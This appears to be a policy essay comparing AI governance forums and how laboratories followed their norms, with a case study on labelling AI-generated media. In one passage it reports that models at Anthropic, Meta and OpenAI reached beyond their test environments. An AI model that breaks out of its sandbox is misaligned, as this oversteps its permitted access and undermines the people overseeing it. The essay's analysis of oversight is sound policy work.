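# Industry-convened and government-convened AI forums: the norms they produced and whether laboratories followed them

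## The forums, and what would count as a changed norm

Since 2016, technology companies and governments have each set up forums to agree on how developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should behave. Some are standing organisations with staff and members, such as the Partnership on AI in San Francisco. Others are a single meeting or a round of negotiations, such as the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The forums produce norms, which are shared expectations about how AI developers should act, whether or not any law requires it. None of the forums makes law. Typical norms are that developers should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and that they should label the images it generates.

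A forum's convener calls it together, chooses its members and sets its agenda. An industry-convened forum is one that companies founded and mainly fund, even if academics or charities are also members. A government-convened forum is one that one or more states call, even if companies sign the result or help to write it. There is a decade of evidence, much of it weak, on whether either kind of forum has changed what AI laboratories (the companies that train the most advanced models) do, and whether it matters who convened it.

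In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The model was FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that sets rules for US brokerage firms and can penalise them. A draft executive order then stalled inside the administration. By late September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a body of their own without government oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information. In about two months, much the same design had moved from a government convener to an industry one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the large American laboratories writing them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI,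 Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### The roster

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 as a non-profit. It has since admitted universities, charities and news organisations as partners. It mainly publishes guidance, for instance on how to disclose that a video is synthetic.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. They consist of five values for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020 with fourteen countries and the European Union as members. Its expert groups wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work until 2024, when its members merged it into the OECD's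 AI work.

The pace and subject of the forums changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2023 forums dealt mostly with frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one today, so a promise about frontier models covers different systems every year.

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments included red-teaming models before release. In red-teaming, a developer's staff or paid outsiders look for ways to get harmful output from a model or bypass its safeguards, so that the developer can fix the problems they find. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale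 AI and Stability AI made similar promises that September.

Five days after the first White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists a board made up of executives from the six firms. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025.

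The G7 started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and in October published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies had no standard way to report how their practices compared with the code until February 2025, when the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework. A later analysis drew on submissions from 20 organisations, and in March 2026 the OECD was piloting a second version of the framework, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*.

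The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the next one, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company tests models for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained more signatories in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. The later summits in Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) had broader agendas.

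The most recent entry dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment;
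- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the others.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

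| Forum | Convener | Members or signatories | Type of output | Who checks the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Six technology companies | Companies, universities, charities, news organisations | Best-practice documents | No independent checker |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | OECD member states | Governments | Principles | Nobody; the OECD follows national policies |
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | Canada and France, with other states | Governments, with appointed experts | Expert reports | Nobody |
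| White House commitments (2023) | US government | Seven companies, then eight more | Voluntary commitments | No appointed checker |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Four AI companies | AI companies, by application | Best-practice documents; a private agreement to share information | The Forum looks at a firm's safety record on entry |
| Hiroshima Process (2023) | G7 governments | Governments; companies report if they choose | Principles and a code of conduct | Companies describe their own practice; the OECD collects the answers |
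| AI summits (2023–2026) | Host governments | Governments; twenty companies for the Seoul text | Declarations of principle; voluntary commitments | Companies publish their own frameworks; no appointed checker |
| White House accord (2026) | US government | Six companies | Voluntary commitment | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |

The last column gives little support for the idea that governments check more than companies do. The 2026 accord has the most elaborate checking of any forum in the table, but it works much like an industry scheme, because the government that convened it had declined to regulate and the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as the point at which industry self-regulation became Washington's formal response to a run of safety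 failures.

Industry-convened and government-convened forums also overlap in practice. The Frontier Model Forum held a side event on safety frameworks at the Paris summit, and Microsoft and the Indian company Infosys co-hosted the OECD's session on Hiroshima Process reporting in New Delhi.

### Principles, best practices and commitments

A principle states a value or goal in general terms. The OECD's text, for example, says that AI should be transparent, robust and accountable. Two companies can do opposite things and both plausibly claim to honour such a principle.

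A best-practice document is a published set of recommendations that nobody has promised to follow. It can still be very specific. For example, in March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on how to share the results of biological safety tests. The brief sorted the results into information for the public, information for trusted experts and information to keep private. A developer can compare its own conduct with these recommendations line by line.

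A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a named company makes and no law enforces. Because the company is named, outsiders can check whether it kept the promise.

The idea that developers should tell outsiders about their safety tests can take all three forms. "AI developers should be open about their systems" is a principle. A guide to which results suit which audience is a best-practice document. A company's announcement that it will publish a test report with every major new model is a commitment, and anyone can check whether the report appears with the next one.

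Some texts fall between these types. The Hiroshima code of conduct lists fairly concrete actions, but it addresses developers in general and has no company signatories. A company that files a report under the OECD framework comes closer to making a commitment, but the report describes its practices and may not promise anything about future ones. The 2026 accord lists things that companies "should" do, which is the language of best practice, but the signatures make it a commitment. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 differs from all of these because its members made the promise to one another.

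Best practice can also become a firmer norm over time. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, wants to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements. A best-practice document may therefore come to matter a great deal even if no one initially promised to follow it.

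### Four levels of evidence

People who say that a forum "worked" may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one of them is often offered as evidence for another:

1. The parties agreed on a text.
2. A company published a policy that matches the text.
3. The company's practice matched its policy.
4. The practice would not have occurred without the forum.

Agreement on a text is usually easy to confirm, since conveners like to publish their successes. One exception is the voluntary framework that came out of the White House's meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government was not making the rules public. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether a company is following it.

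A matching policy is also public, or should be. Matching practice is harder to establish, because most of the relevant conduct takes place inside the company, and the best available account is often the company's own. "Follow-through" means evidence at this level, that is, evidence that a company did what it promised. A forum's counterfactual effect is the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the forum. Nobody can observe this effect directly, so one has to infer it from dates, from comparisons with other companies, or from what people inside the company say about why it acted.

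A hypothetical company joins a government-convened forum in July and signs a document promising to have outsiders red-team each major model before release. The signed document establishes that a text exists. In September the company publishes a matching policy on its website. In December it releases a model with documentation that names two outside firms that attacked the model for three weeks and lists what they found. If those firms confirm the account, practice has matched policy, and the company would get full marks on a scorecard of the forum's promises.

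If the company had already hired the same two firms to test its previous two models, both released before July, then the forum did not cause the testing. All the evidence of follow-through is still sound, but the forum may have had no effect on this company.

OpenAI did something close to this. It engaged more than fifty outside experts to probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do external red-teaming.

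Such a promise may still have an effect, though. Without it, the company might have dropped the outside testers the following year, when a rival was about to release first and three weeks had become harder to spare. If the promise prevented that, comparing July with December would not show the forum's effect. The promise may also have led another signatory that had no testers to hire some. The informative cases are therefore companies that changed their practices soon after signing, and times when keeping the promise put a company at a disadvantage.

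Comparing members with non-members also raises the problem of selection effects, which are differences between the two groups that existed before anyone joined. Suppose ten companies join a forum and ten stay out. A year later, eight members and three non-members use outside testers, so the forum seems to account for the gap of five companies. But if seven of the members and three of the non-members already used outside testers before the forum existed, the members' increase minus the non-members' increase is (8 − 7) − (3 − 3) = 1. The forum then accounts for one company's change, and only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

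The Frontier Model Forum requires firms to show a track record of safety before they can join. Careful firms are therefore over-represented from the start, and a finding that members are more careful than outsiders would be weak evidence of the Forum's influence. Some of its documents raise the same problem. The Forum describes its July 2024 security brief as a baseline understanding of how firms currently approach the subject, so members' practice should match the brief even if the brief did not influence them.

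The effect of the 2026 accord will be hard to isolate. After Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, the signatories agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into outside systems. OpenAI also faces a class action over one of these incidents, as Duball reported, and Anthropic has warned prospective investors about legal claims. These laboratories have strong reasons to tighten their test environments whether or not they sign anything. If the six companies have fewer such incidents in 2027, the accord will be one of several possible explanations. It would be a more convincing one if they had also adopted the parts that neither lawsuits nor bad publicity would have forced on them, such as the independent board committee.

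## Who is in the room, and what text comes out

The public record covers who could join the Partnership on AI, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, who paid, who wrote the text and who had to agree to it. The forums wrote most of that record themselves, so it is more informative about formal rules than about who won which argument. It is still enough to test the common belief that companies write narrow technical practices and governments write broad statements of values.

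### The Partnership on AI

Technology companies funded the Partnership on AI's first years with multi-year grants but held only half the seats on its board. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. Six directors from civil society, universities and foundations therefore joined six from Apple and the founding companies, with Google and DeepMind alternating in one seat. The board approves the overall strategy and every partnership application. Directors have no say in the findings of individual projects, so they cannot overrule a recommendation that would cost the founding companies money.

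The Partnership on AI (PAI) quickly took in outsiders. Nearly two dozen organisations joined in May 2017, including Intel, eBay, Salesforce and SAP as well as non-profits that work on privacy and human rights, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*. The *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists more than a hundred partners, among them the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), UNICEF, the BBC and one government body, the Korea AI Safety Institute.

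Each company that joins the Partnership makes an annual contribution. The Partnership accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, not tied to a project, though a company can stop giving. Its revenue was $10.2 million in 2018, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. It then ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. Revenue recovered to $9.0 million in 2024. In 2025 companies supplied 53% of the money and foundations 47%, so by funding the Partnership only just counts as an industry-convened forum.

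Not every non-profit was satisfied with half the board seats. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it had joined in the hope of helping to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It left about a year later, on 13 October 2020. In its resignation letter, it complained first that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It added that it had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

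Access Now also found the Partnership's documents of little use. It wanted human rights impact assessments and an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. Members' views differed too much for them to agree on anything close to that. The same would probably happen in any forum that decides by consensus and includes sellers of the technology. The OECD Principles, which governments wrote, do not prohibit any use of AI either.

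The complaint about influence is harder to dismiss, because Access Now had been to the meetings and had wanted a different result. Still, it is one partner's impression after one year, and a partner might not notice if a company quietly changed a policy. The ACLU, the free-expression group Article 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute were still partners in 2025, but that is also weak evidence about influence, since an organisation may stay for the information and contacts.

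The Partnership on AI published its main text for AI laboratories, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, in 2023, three years after Access Now left. It covers models that companies train on large, general datasets and that others can adapt to many uses. According to the Partnership's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, the drafting started with a steering committee formed in December 2022, with members from the ACLU, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. A workshop with IBM followed in April 2023, and a working group met over the summer.

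The web version of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* names fifteen members of that group. Eight worked for companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), five for research institutes or think tanks, and two for the Partnership itself, including Madhulika Srikumar, who led the project. People from more than forty institutions took part. The Partnership on AI (2023) released the text in London on 24 October, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, and invited public comment until January. In July 2024 it responded to the comments with a separate document on openly released models.

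To use the guidance, a developer chooses one of three types of model and one of four types of release on the Partnership's website. The site generates a list of guidelines. Most include baseline practices and some further practices for developers that want to do more. All 22 guidelines apply to frontier models that the developer keeps behind a controlled interface. The Partnership also recommends releasing those models in stages until the developer has demonstrated adequate safeguards. Many guidelines cover testing, security and incident reports. The last seven cover effects on society, including environmental impact, human rights and severe disruption of the labour market.

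The guidance is not binding. The Partnership attached a warning that readers should not take it as the view of the contributors or their employers. Executives of Meta, Microsoft and IBM praised the text at its launch, but their statements did not commit their companies to applying it.

### The OECD Principles

At the OECD, outside experts advise, officials draft and ministers adopt. The background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the process. In May 2018 the committee of national officials that handles digital policy agreed to form an expert group. The group had more than fifty members, from governments, companies, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies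 and approved the draft at a special meeting in March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, and in June G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it.

Member governments pay for this work through regular dues and voluntary contributions to particular projects. Business, unions and civil society have had a formal role in the OECD's digital policy work since 2008, taking part in meetings and seeing most documents, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). They cannot vote. Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council makes recommendations by mutual agreement of its members, so any government can block a text by objecting. A government can also abstain, in which case the recommendation does not apply to it.

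This rule probably explains some of the wording of the five principles, which are full of qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible and useful". The phrase "consistent with the state of the art" appears four times, with slight variations. These qualifiers help dozens of governments agree, but they also make it harder to show that a company or government has broken a principle. They also help the text last. The OECD has revised it only twice, although the systems it covers have changed greatly.

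The OECD's members first revised its AI Principles in November 2023, updating the definition of an AI system so that it clearly included systems that generate content. In a larger revision in May 2024, they added passages on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and said that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. By then, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the Principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

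Governments that adhere to an OECD recommendation make a political commitment, not a legal one, and the other members expect them to do their best to follow it. The OECD AI Principles also call on "all AI actors", including companies, to put the principles into practice. But companies did not sign them, and a database of AI governance documents, AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*, classes them as applying mainly to governments. The official 2024 review, by the same committee that wrote the Principles, concluded that they were a useful reference for national policymaking, which is only indirectly related to what a laboratory does before it releases a model.

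### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership began as a Canadian and French plan for an "International Panel on AI", a counterpart to the UN's panel of climate scientists. According to Brookings, the United States stayed out at first, then joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The first Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the founders changed the name. The United States also wanted the OECD to host the secretariat and the partnership to be based on the OECD Principles.

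Only governments could be members, and they supplied the experts. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that in the first year the experts sat in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. National centres in Montreal and Paris supported the groups. Brookings argues that in practice this put two countries in charge of all the substantive work, and that the other members felt little ownership of it.

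Money was a problem from the start. To attract members, the founders had let them expect small, voluntary or in-kind contributions. It is also nearly impossible for one government to fund another's research centre. Staff came and went as a result. Brookings puts the minimum for a new international body at five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. The Partnership on AI has had more than five million every year since 2017, but the Frontier Model Forum has published steadily on less, so money may not have been the deciding factor.

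The members also disagreed about what the Global Partnership was for. Many of the experts believed they had come to recommend policy. The United States and some large European governments insisted that officials would set the norms at the OECD and the European Commission, and that the experts should produce practical tools to help carry them out.

The groups produced a framework, proposals and a report, none of which is a rule for a company about to release a frontier model. The data governance group published a first version of its framework in November 2020. In 2022 the responsible AI group proposed a series of contests for projects that put responsible AI into practice, and tools to judge whether AI projects advance the UN's development goals, according to the Global Partnership's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*. In December 2024 the OECD published the same group's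 report on a two-year project to help responsible AI projects grow.

No formal evaluation of the Global Partnership's influence seems to exist. The closest is a Brookings commentary, which concludes that confusion about the mission led to "a dearth of useful outputs" and low visibility. The commentary clearly favors the OECD and does not count who used the reports. By its account, the forum's largest success was diplomatic, because membership nearly doubled from 15 to 29.

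GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, bringing together 44 member countries (OECD, 2024). Under *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (OECD, 2024), all members have equal standing whether or not they belong to the OECD, and they admit new members by consensus. A single country could therefore block a candidate, as Science|Business pointed out in *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024). National governments still fund the expert centres, which by the time of the merger included one in Tokyo.

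The combined body still uses the GPAI name. Its Plenary meets twice a year to approve the work programme and endorse policy outputs, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, and Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. The expert work also continues. In May 2026 CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, organised a workshop in Brazil for 75 officials and experts, according to its *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026).

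### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the smallest of the four forums. At its launch, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, that would admit hardly anyone except the company with the best new model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines it, for membership, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others in wide use for at least twelve months. A company somewhat less than a year behind the leader can therefore qualify.

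A firm has to pass three tests to join. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets them out:

- **Capability.** The firm shows that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record.** It acknowledges publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publishes guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It also shows that it supports outside safety research and that its internal safety reviews can delay or suspend a release.
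- **Contribution.** It takes part in the Forum's work and commits to funding it for at least three years.

Apart from the agreement to share information, these entry conditions are the closest the Forum comes to making rules. To join, a company may have to publish a policy or set up a review process it did not have before. It is unclear whether any company has had to do so. The four founders did not have to apply, and Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, may already have met the conditions.

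The Frontier Model Forum's board consists of six company executives and no outside directors. According to the Forum's annual report, four of the six have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. The Forum falls under the US tax category for trade associations, whereas the Partnership on AI is a charity. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it does answer government consultations, and it testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

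Member fees fund the Forum, and its revenue for the 2025 financial year was about half a million dollars per firm. The Forum manages a separate $12 million fund for safety research, to which its four founding firms and several philanthropic donors contributed. One grant paid for a test of 322 questions on practical virology, which developers can use to measure how much a model would help someone working with viruses.

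The Forum's main product is the issue brief, a short paper on one subject. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists eighteen briefs published between October 2023 and July 2026, and five longer technical reports on safety frameworks. The first brief, *What is Red Teaming?*, came out on the same day as the Partnership on AI's guidance. Later briefs cover security practices, biological safety tests, measuring the computing power used in training, and whether developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. Eight of the eighteen titles contain the word "preliminary", "early" or "emerging".

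The Frontier Model Forum's member firms supply most of the material, and outside specialists advise. The Forum held working-group meetings for its biology briefs every two months, with biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies. One brief, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus among the firms on how capable a model has to be in biology before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum also recently published a first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and is taking public comments on it until 21 December 2026.

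### Three texts on stopping a model

The OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum have each written about stopping or withdrawing an AI system, so they can be compared on that subject.

| | OECD Principles, as revised in 2024 | Partnership on AI guidance, 2023 | Frontier Model Forum entry conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any AI system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways | Taking a frontier model out of service | Holding back a frontier model before or after release |
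| Key words | "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" | "criteria for determining when to retire models" | reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment" |
| Addressee | Adhering governments, and everyone who builds or operates AI | Companies that train frontier models | Companies that want to join |
| What an outsider could check | Very little | Whether the company has written criteria | Whether the company has such a review process |

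The OECD passage has by far the widest scope, covering a bank's credit-scoring software as well as a chatbot. It is also the vaguest about who should act, since it says that mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate" but not who should put them there. The other two passages each require something that a company either has or lacks.

None of the three texts specifies how dangerous a system has to be before somebody stops it. A company could satisfy the Partnership's guideline with a document it never uses, and the Forum's condition with a review process that has never delayed anything. The OECD passage is the most demanding in one respect, because it concerns whether people can actually shut the system down. That standard is hard to meet for openly released models. The Partnership noted that a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot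 later withdraw the systems other people build with them, a caveat the OECD text does not include.

The common belief about the two conveners therefore fits the Frontier Model Forum and the OECD quite well, but not the Partnership on AI, where companies and non-profits together wrote about wages, human rights and carbon emissions. On labour, the Partnership is also much more precise than the OECD. The OECD's members listed "internationally recognised labour rights" among the values that AI actors should respect. The Partnership's baseline practice is to pay people who label training data more than the local living wage, either directly or through contractors.

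Governments sometimes write specific texts, as they did in the Hiroshima code of conduct. The governments in the Global Partnership on AI wanted tools from their experts and tried to keep the experts away from policy.

A better explanation is that the range of subjects in a text depends on who takes part in drafting it, and its precision depends on whom it addresses. The Forum's members are six companies with similar worries about weapons and cyberattacks, and none of the eighteen briefs is about jobs, bias or copyright. The Partnership's drafters included civil-society groups, and a third of its guidelines are about society. Authors can describe steps in building and releasing a model when they address the developers of that kind of model, but they can hardly avoid being general when they address every government and every user of AI. This pattern comes from four forums and might not hold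 in others.

Follow-through requires a text precise enough to check and someone who has promised to follow it. These forums have mostly provided only one of the two. Governments have promised to honour the OECD Principles, but no company has promised to follow the more precise guidance and briefs.

### The case for each convener

The best argument for letting companies convene forums is their expertise. Few organisations have trained a frontier model, and advice about securing or testing one is likely to be wrong unless people who have done it take part. Governments can invite such people too, as the OECD did with its expert group, but company staff may speak more freely among themselves, particularly about a flaw in a safeguard or a biological test result that would help an attacker. The OECD gives business, unions and civil society access to most documents, which is good for openness but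 would be a poor way to handle such information.

The dates only weakly support another common argument for industry, that it works faster. The Frontier Model Forum published its first brief three months after its launch. The Partnership on AI took ten months from forming its steering committee to releasing its guidance, and the OECD took twelve from agreeing to form an expert group to adopting the Principles. The G7 governments produced the Hiroshima principles and code in five months. A small group seems to help more than a corporate convener does. Industry has a clear lead in keeping up with developments in AI. The Forum published six briefs in the first seven months of 2026, whereas the OECD has revised its Principles twice since 2019.

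Governments have a better claim than companies to decide what society should tolerate. Nobody elected the Frontier Model Forum's board, and the people most likely to suffer from a badly tested model have no seat on it. Governments can also bring in countries that have no large AI company. Companies have a reason to take a government's voluntary text seriously, because the same government may later turn it into law. The OECD Principles even recommend that governments review their regulatory frameworks for AI. The strength of this implied threat depends on whether companies expect the government to legislate. The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 had little reason to expect legislation, since the administration had already declined to regulate.

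Government-convened forums do not guarantee the public a voice either. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* describes the summits as often closer to trade shows. The 2026 summit in New Delhi gave civil society more ways to take part, but according to the article, these have not yet led to real influence over decisions. Access Now made much the same complaint about the Partnership on AI six years earlier.

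### Five days in July 2023

The two kinds of forum also draw on each other. Company staff sat in the OECD's expert group. The Frontier Model Forum was a founding member of the consortium that the US government's AI Safety Institute set up in February 2024. The Partnership on AI welcomed the White House commitments of 2023 and presented its own guidance as a way to add detail to such promises.

The closest link between government-convened and industry-convened forums dates from July 2023. In commitments that the White House published on 21 July, seven companies promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards and best practices and for sharing information about emerging risks. On 26 July four of the seven announced the Frontier Model Forum, whose aims included best practices and information sharing. In their launch statement, reposted as *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google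 and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, the founders credited earlier work by the American and British governments, the EU, the OECD and the G7.

The four companies had almost certainly been planning the Forum before they signed the government commitment, because competitors can hardly agree on aims, membership criteria and a public statement in five days. White House officials may have pressed them to do so during the negotiations, or the companies may equally have had the plan already and offered it as something they could safely promise. The public record does not show which.

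The promise was also easy to keep. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had helped found the Partnership on AI, which was already writing guidance on the safe release of models, so on the day they signed they could plausibly have argued that they belonged to a suitable forum.

Amazon and Meta made the promise in July 2023 and joined the Frontier Model Forum ten months later. Six of the seven original signatories were then members, all except Inflection. None of the eight companies that made similar promises that September is on the Forum's 2025 member list. Several of them, such as Adobe and Salesforce, do not compete to build the most capable models and might have failed the capability test. So Amazon and Meta may have joined because of the promise, or because their main competitors were already members.

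## Labelling AI-generated media under several conveners

The forums described so far mostly wrote about different subjects, which makes it hard to separate the convener's influence from the subject's. Labelling AI-generated media allows a better comparison because several conveners have addressed it. The Partnership on AI, the White House, the European Union, a coalition of technology companies and a security conference have all written rules on telling people that a picture, recording or video came from an AI system. Outsiders can also check compliance without a company's help, by posting an AI-generated image on a social network and looking for a label.

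### How a label reaches the viewer

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file. When an AI tool generates an image, it can write a record into the file that gives the tool's name and the time, and add a digital signature, which is a code computed from the image and the record with a secret key. If anyone later alters the image or the record, the signature no longer matches, and software that reads the file can detect the change. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Amazon, Google and Meta. Companies call the records Content Credentials.

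These records are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and a website may do the same when it compresses uploads or converts them to another format. Text copied from a chat window cannot carry a record. A missing record also does not show whether an image is AI-generated, since most genuine photographs have none either.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, such as a faint pattern in an image's pixels or in a model's choice of words. An image watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Cropping, rotation, heavy compression or re-recording can weaken a watermark, as can paraphrasing or translating watermarked text. Short texts have too few words to hold a reliable signal. A detector built for one company's watermark will generally miss another's.

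A viewer therefore sees a label only if the tool marks the file, the mark survives editing and uploading, and the platform looks for the mark and displays it. The five conveners' rules differ a good deal in which of these steps they cover.

### Five texts on one norm

The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, published in February 2023 after feedback from more than a hundred organisations and experts, covers all three steps. It distinguishes direct disclosure, which a viewer can see or hear, from indirect disclosure, which is embedded in the file, as with C2PA. Under the framework, companies that build AI tools should make their best efforts to embed marks, and platforms should disclose synthetic content when they confidently detect it. Supporters agree to contribute a case study every year. The Partnership ruled out auditing or certifying anyone, and on the framework's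 website it advises readers to treat the framework "like a constitution, not a set of laws".

In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised mechanisms that would let users tell whether audio or visual content was AI-generated, using "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". They set no deadline and did not promise to label content made with other companies' tools.

In February 2024 twenty companies signed an accord on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on foreign and defence policy. They promised "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI content, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Their eight commitments included watermarking, labelling and public education, but covered only content meant to deceive voters. The conference describes itself as the accord's convener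 in *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, so the accord was not clearly convened by either industry or government.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a large company at €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

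Companies can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. Under the code, providers agree to give images, audio and video both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. For plain text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), a watermark is enough. Providers must also offer a free detector, with limited exceptions for heavy use of smaller services, and by 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work with one another's.

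| Instrument | Convener | What companies should do | Who signed or joined | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA standard | Adobe and other companies | Write and read signed records in one format | Companies that adopt it | None | Software verifies signatures; nobody checks whether platforms show labels |
| Partnership on AI framework (2023) | Partnership on AI | Embed marks; label synthetic content on platforms | 18 supporters | A case study each year | Nobody |
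| White House commitment (2023) | US government | Provenance, watermarking or both, for audio and visual content | Seven companies, then eight more | No date for delivery | No appointed checker |
| Munich accord (2024) | Munich Security Conference | Take precautions against deceptive election content | Twenty companies, later 27 | The 2024 elections | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code (2026) | European Union | Mark all synthetic content; signatories use metadata and a watermark and offer a detector | The law binds all providers; 103 signed the code's provider section | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | National authorities |

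The code drew far more signatures than the earlier promises did. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of whom signed the section on providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI were not on the list. Adobe has been a leading backer of C2PA, and Amazon and TikTok sit on its steering committee, so their absence does not necessarily mean they oppose labels.

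The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that companies that do not sign the code must show compliance with the law by other means and may receive more requests for information. This gives companies a practical reason to sign that no earlier instrument offered.

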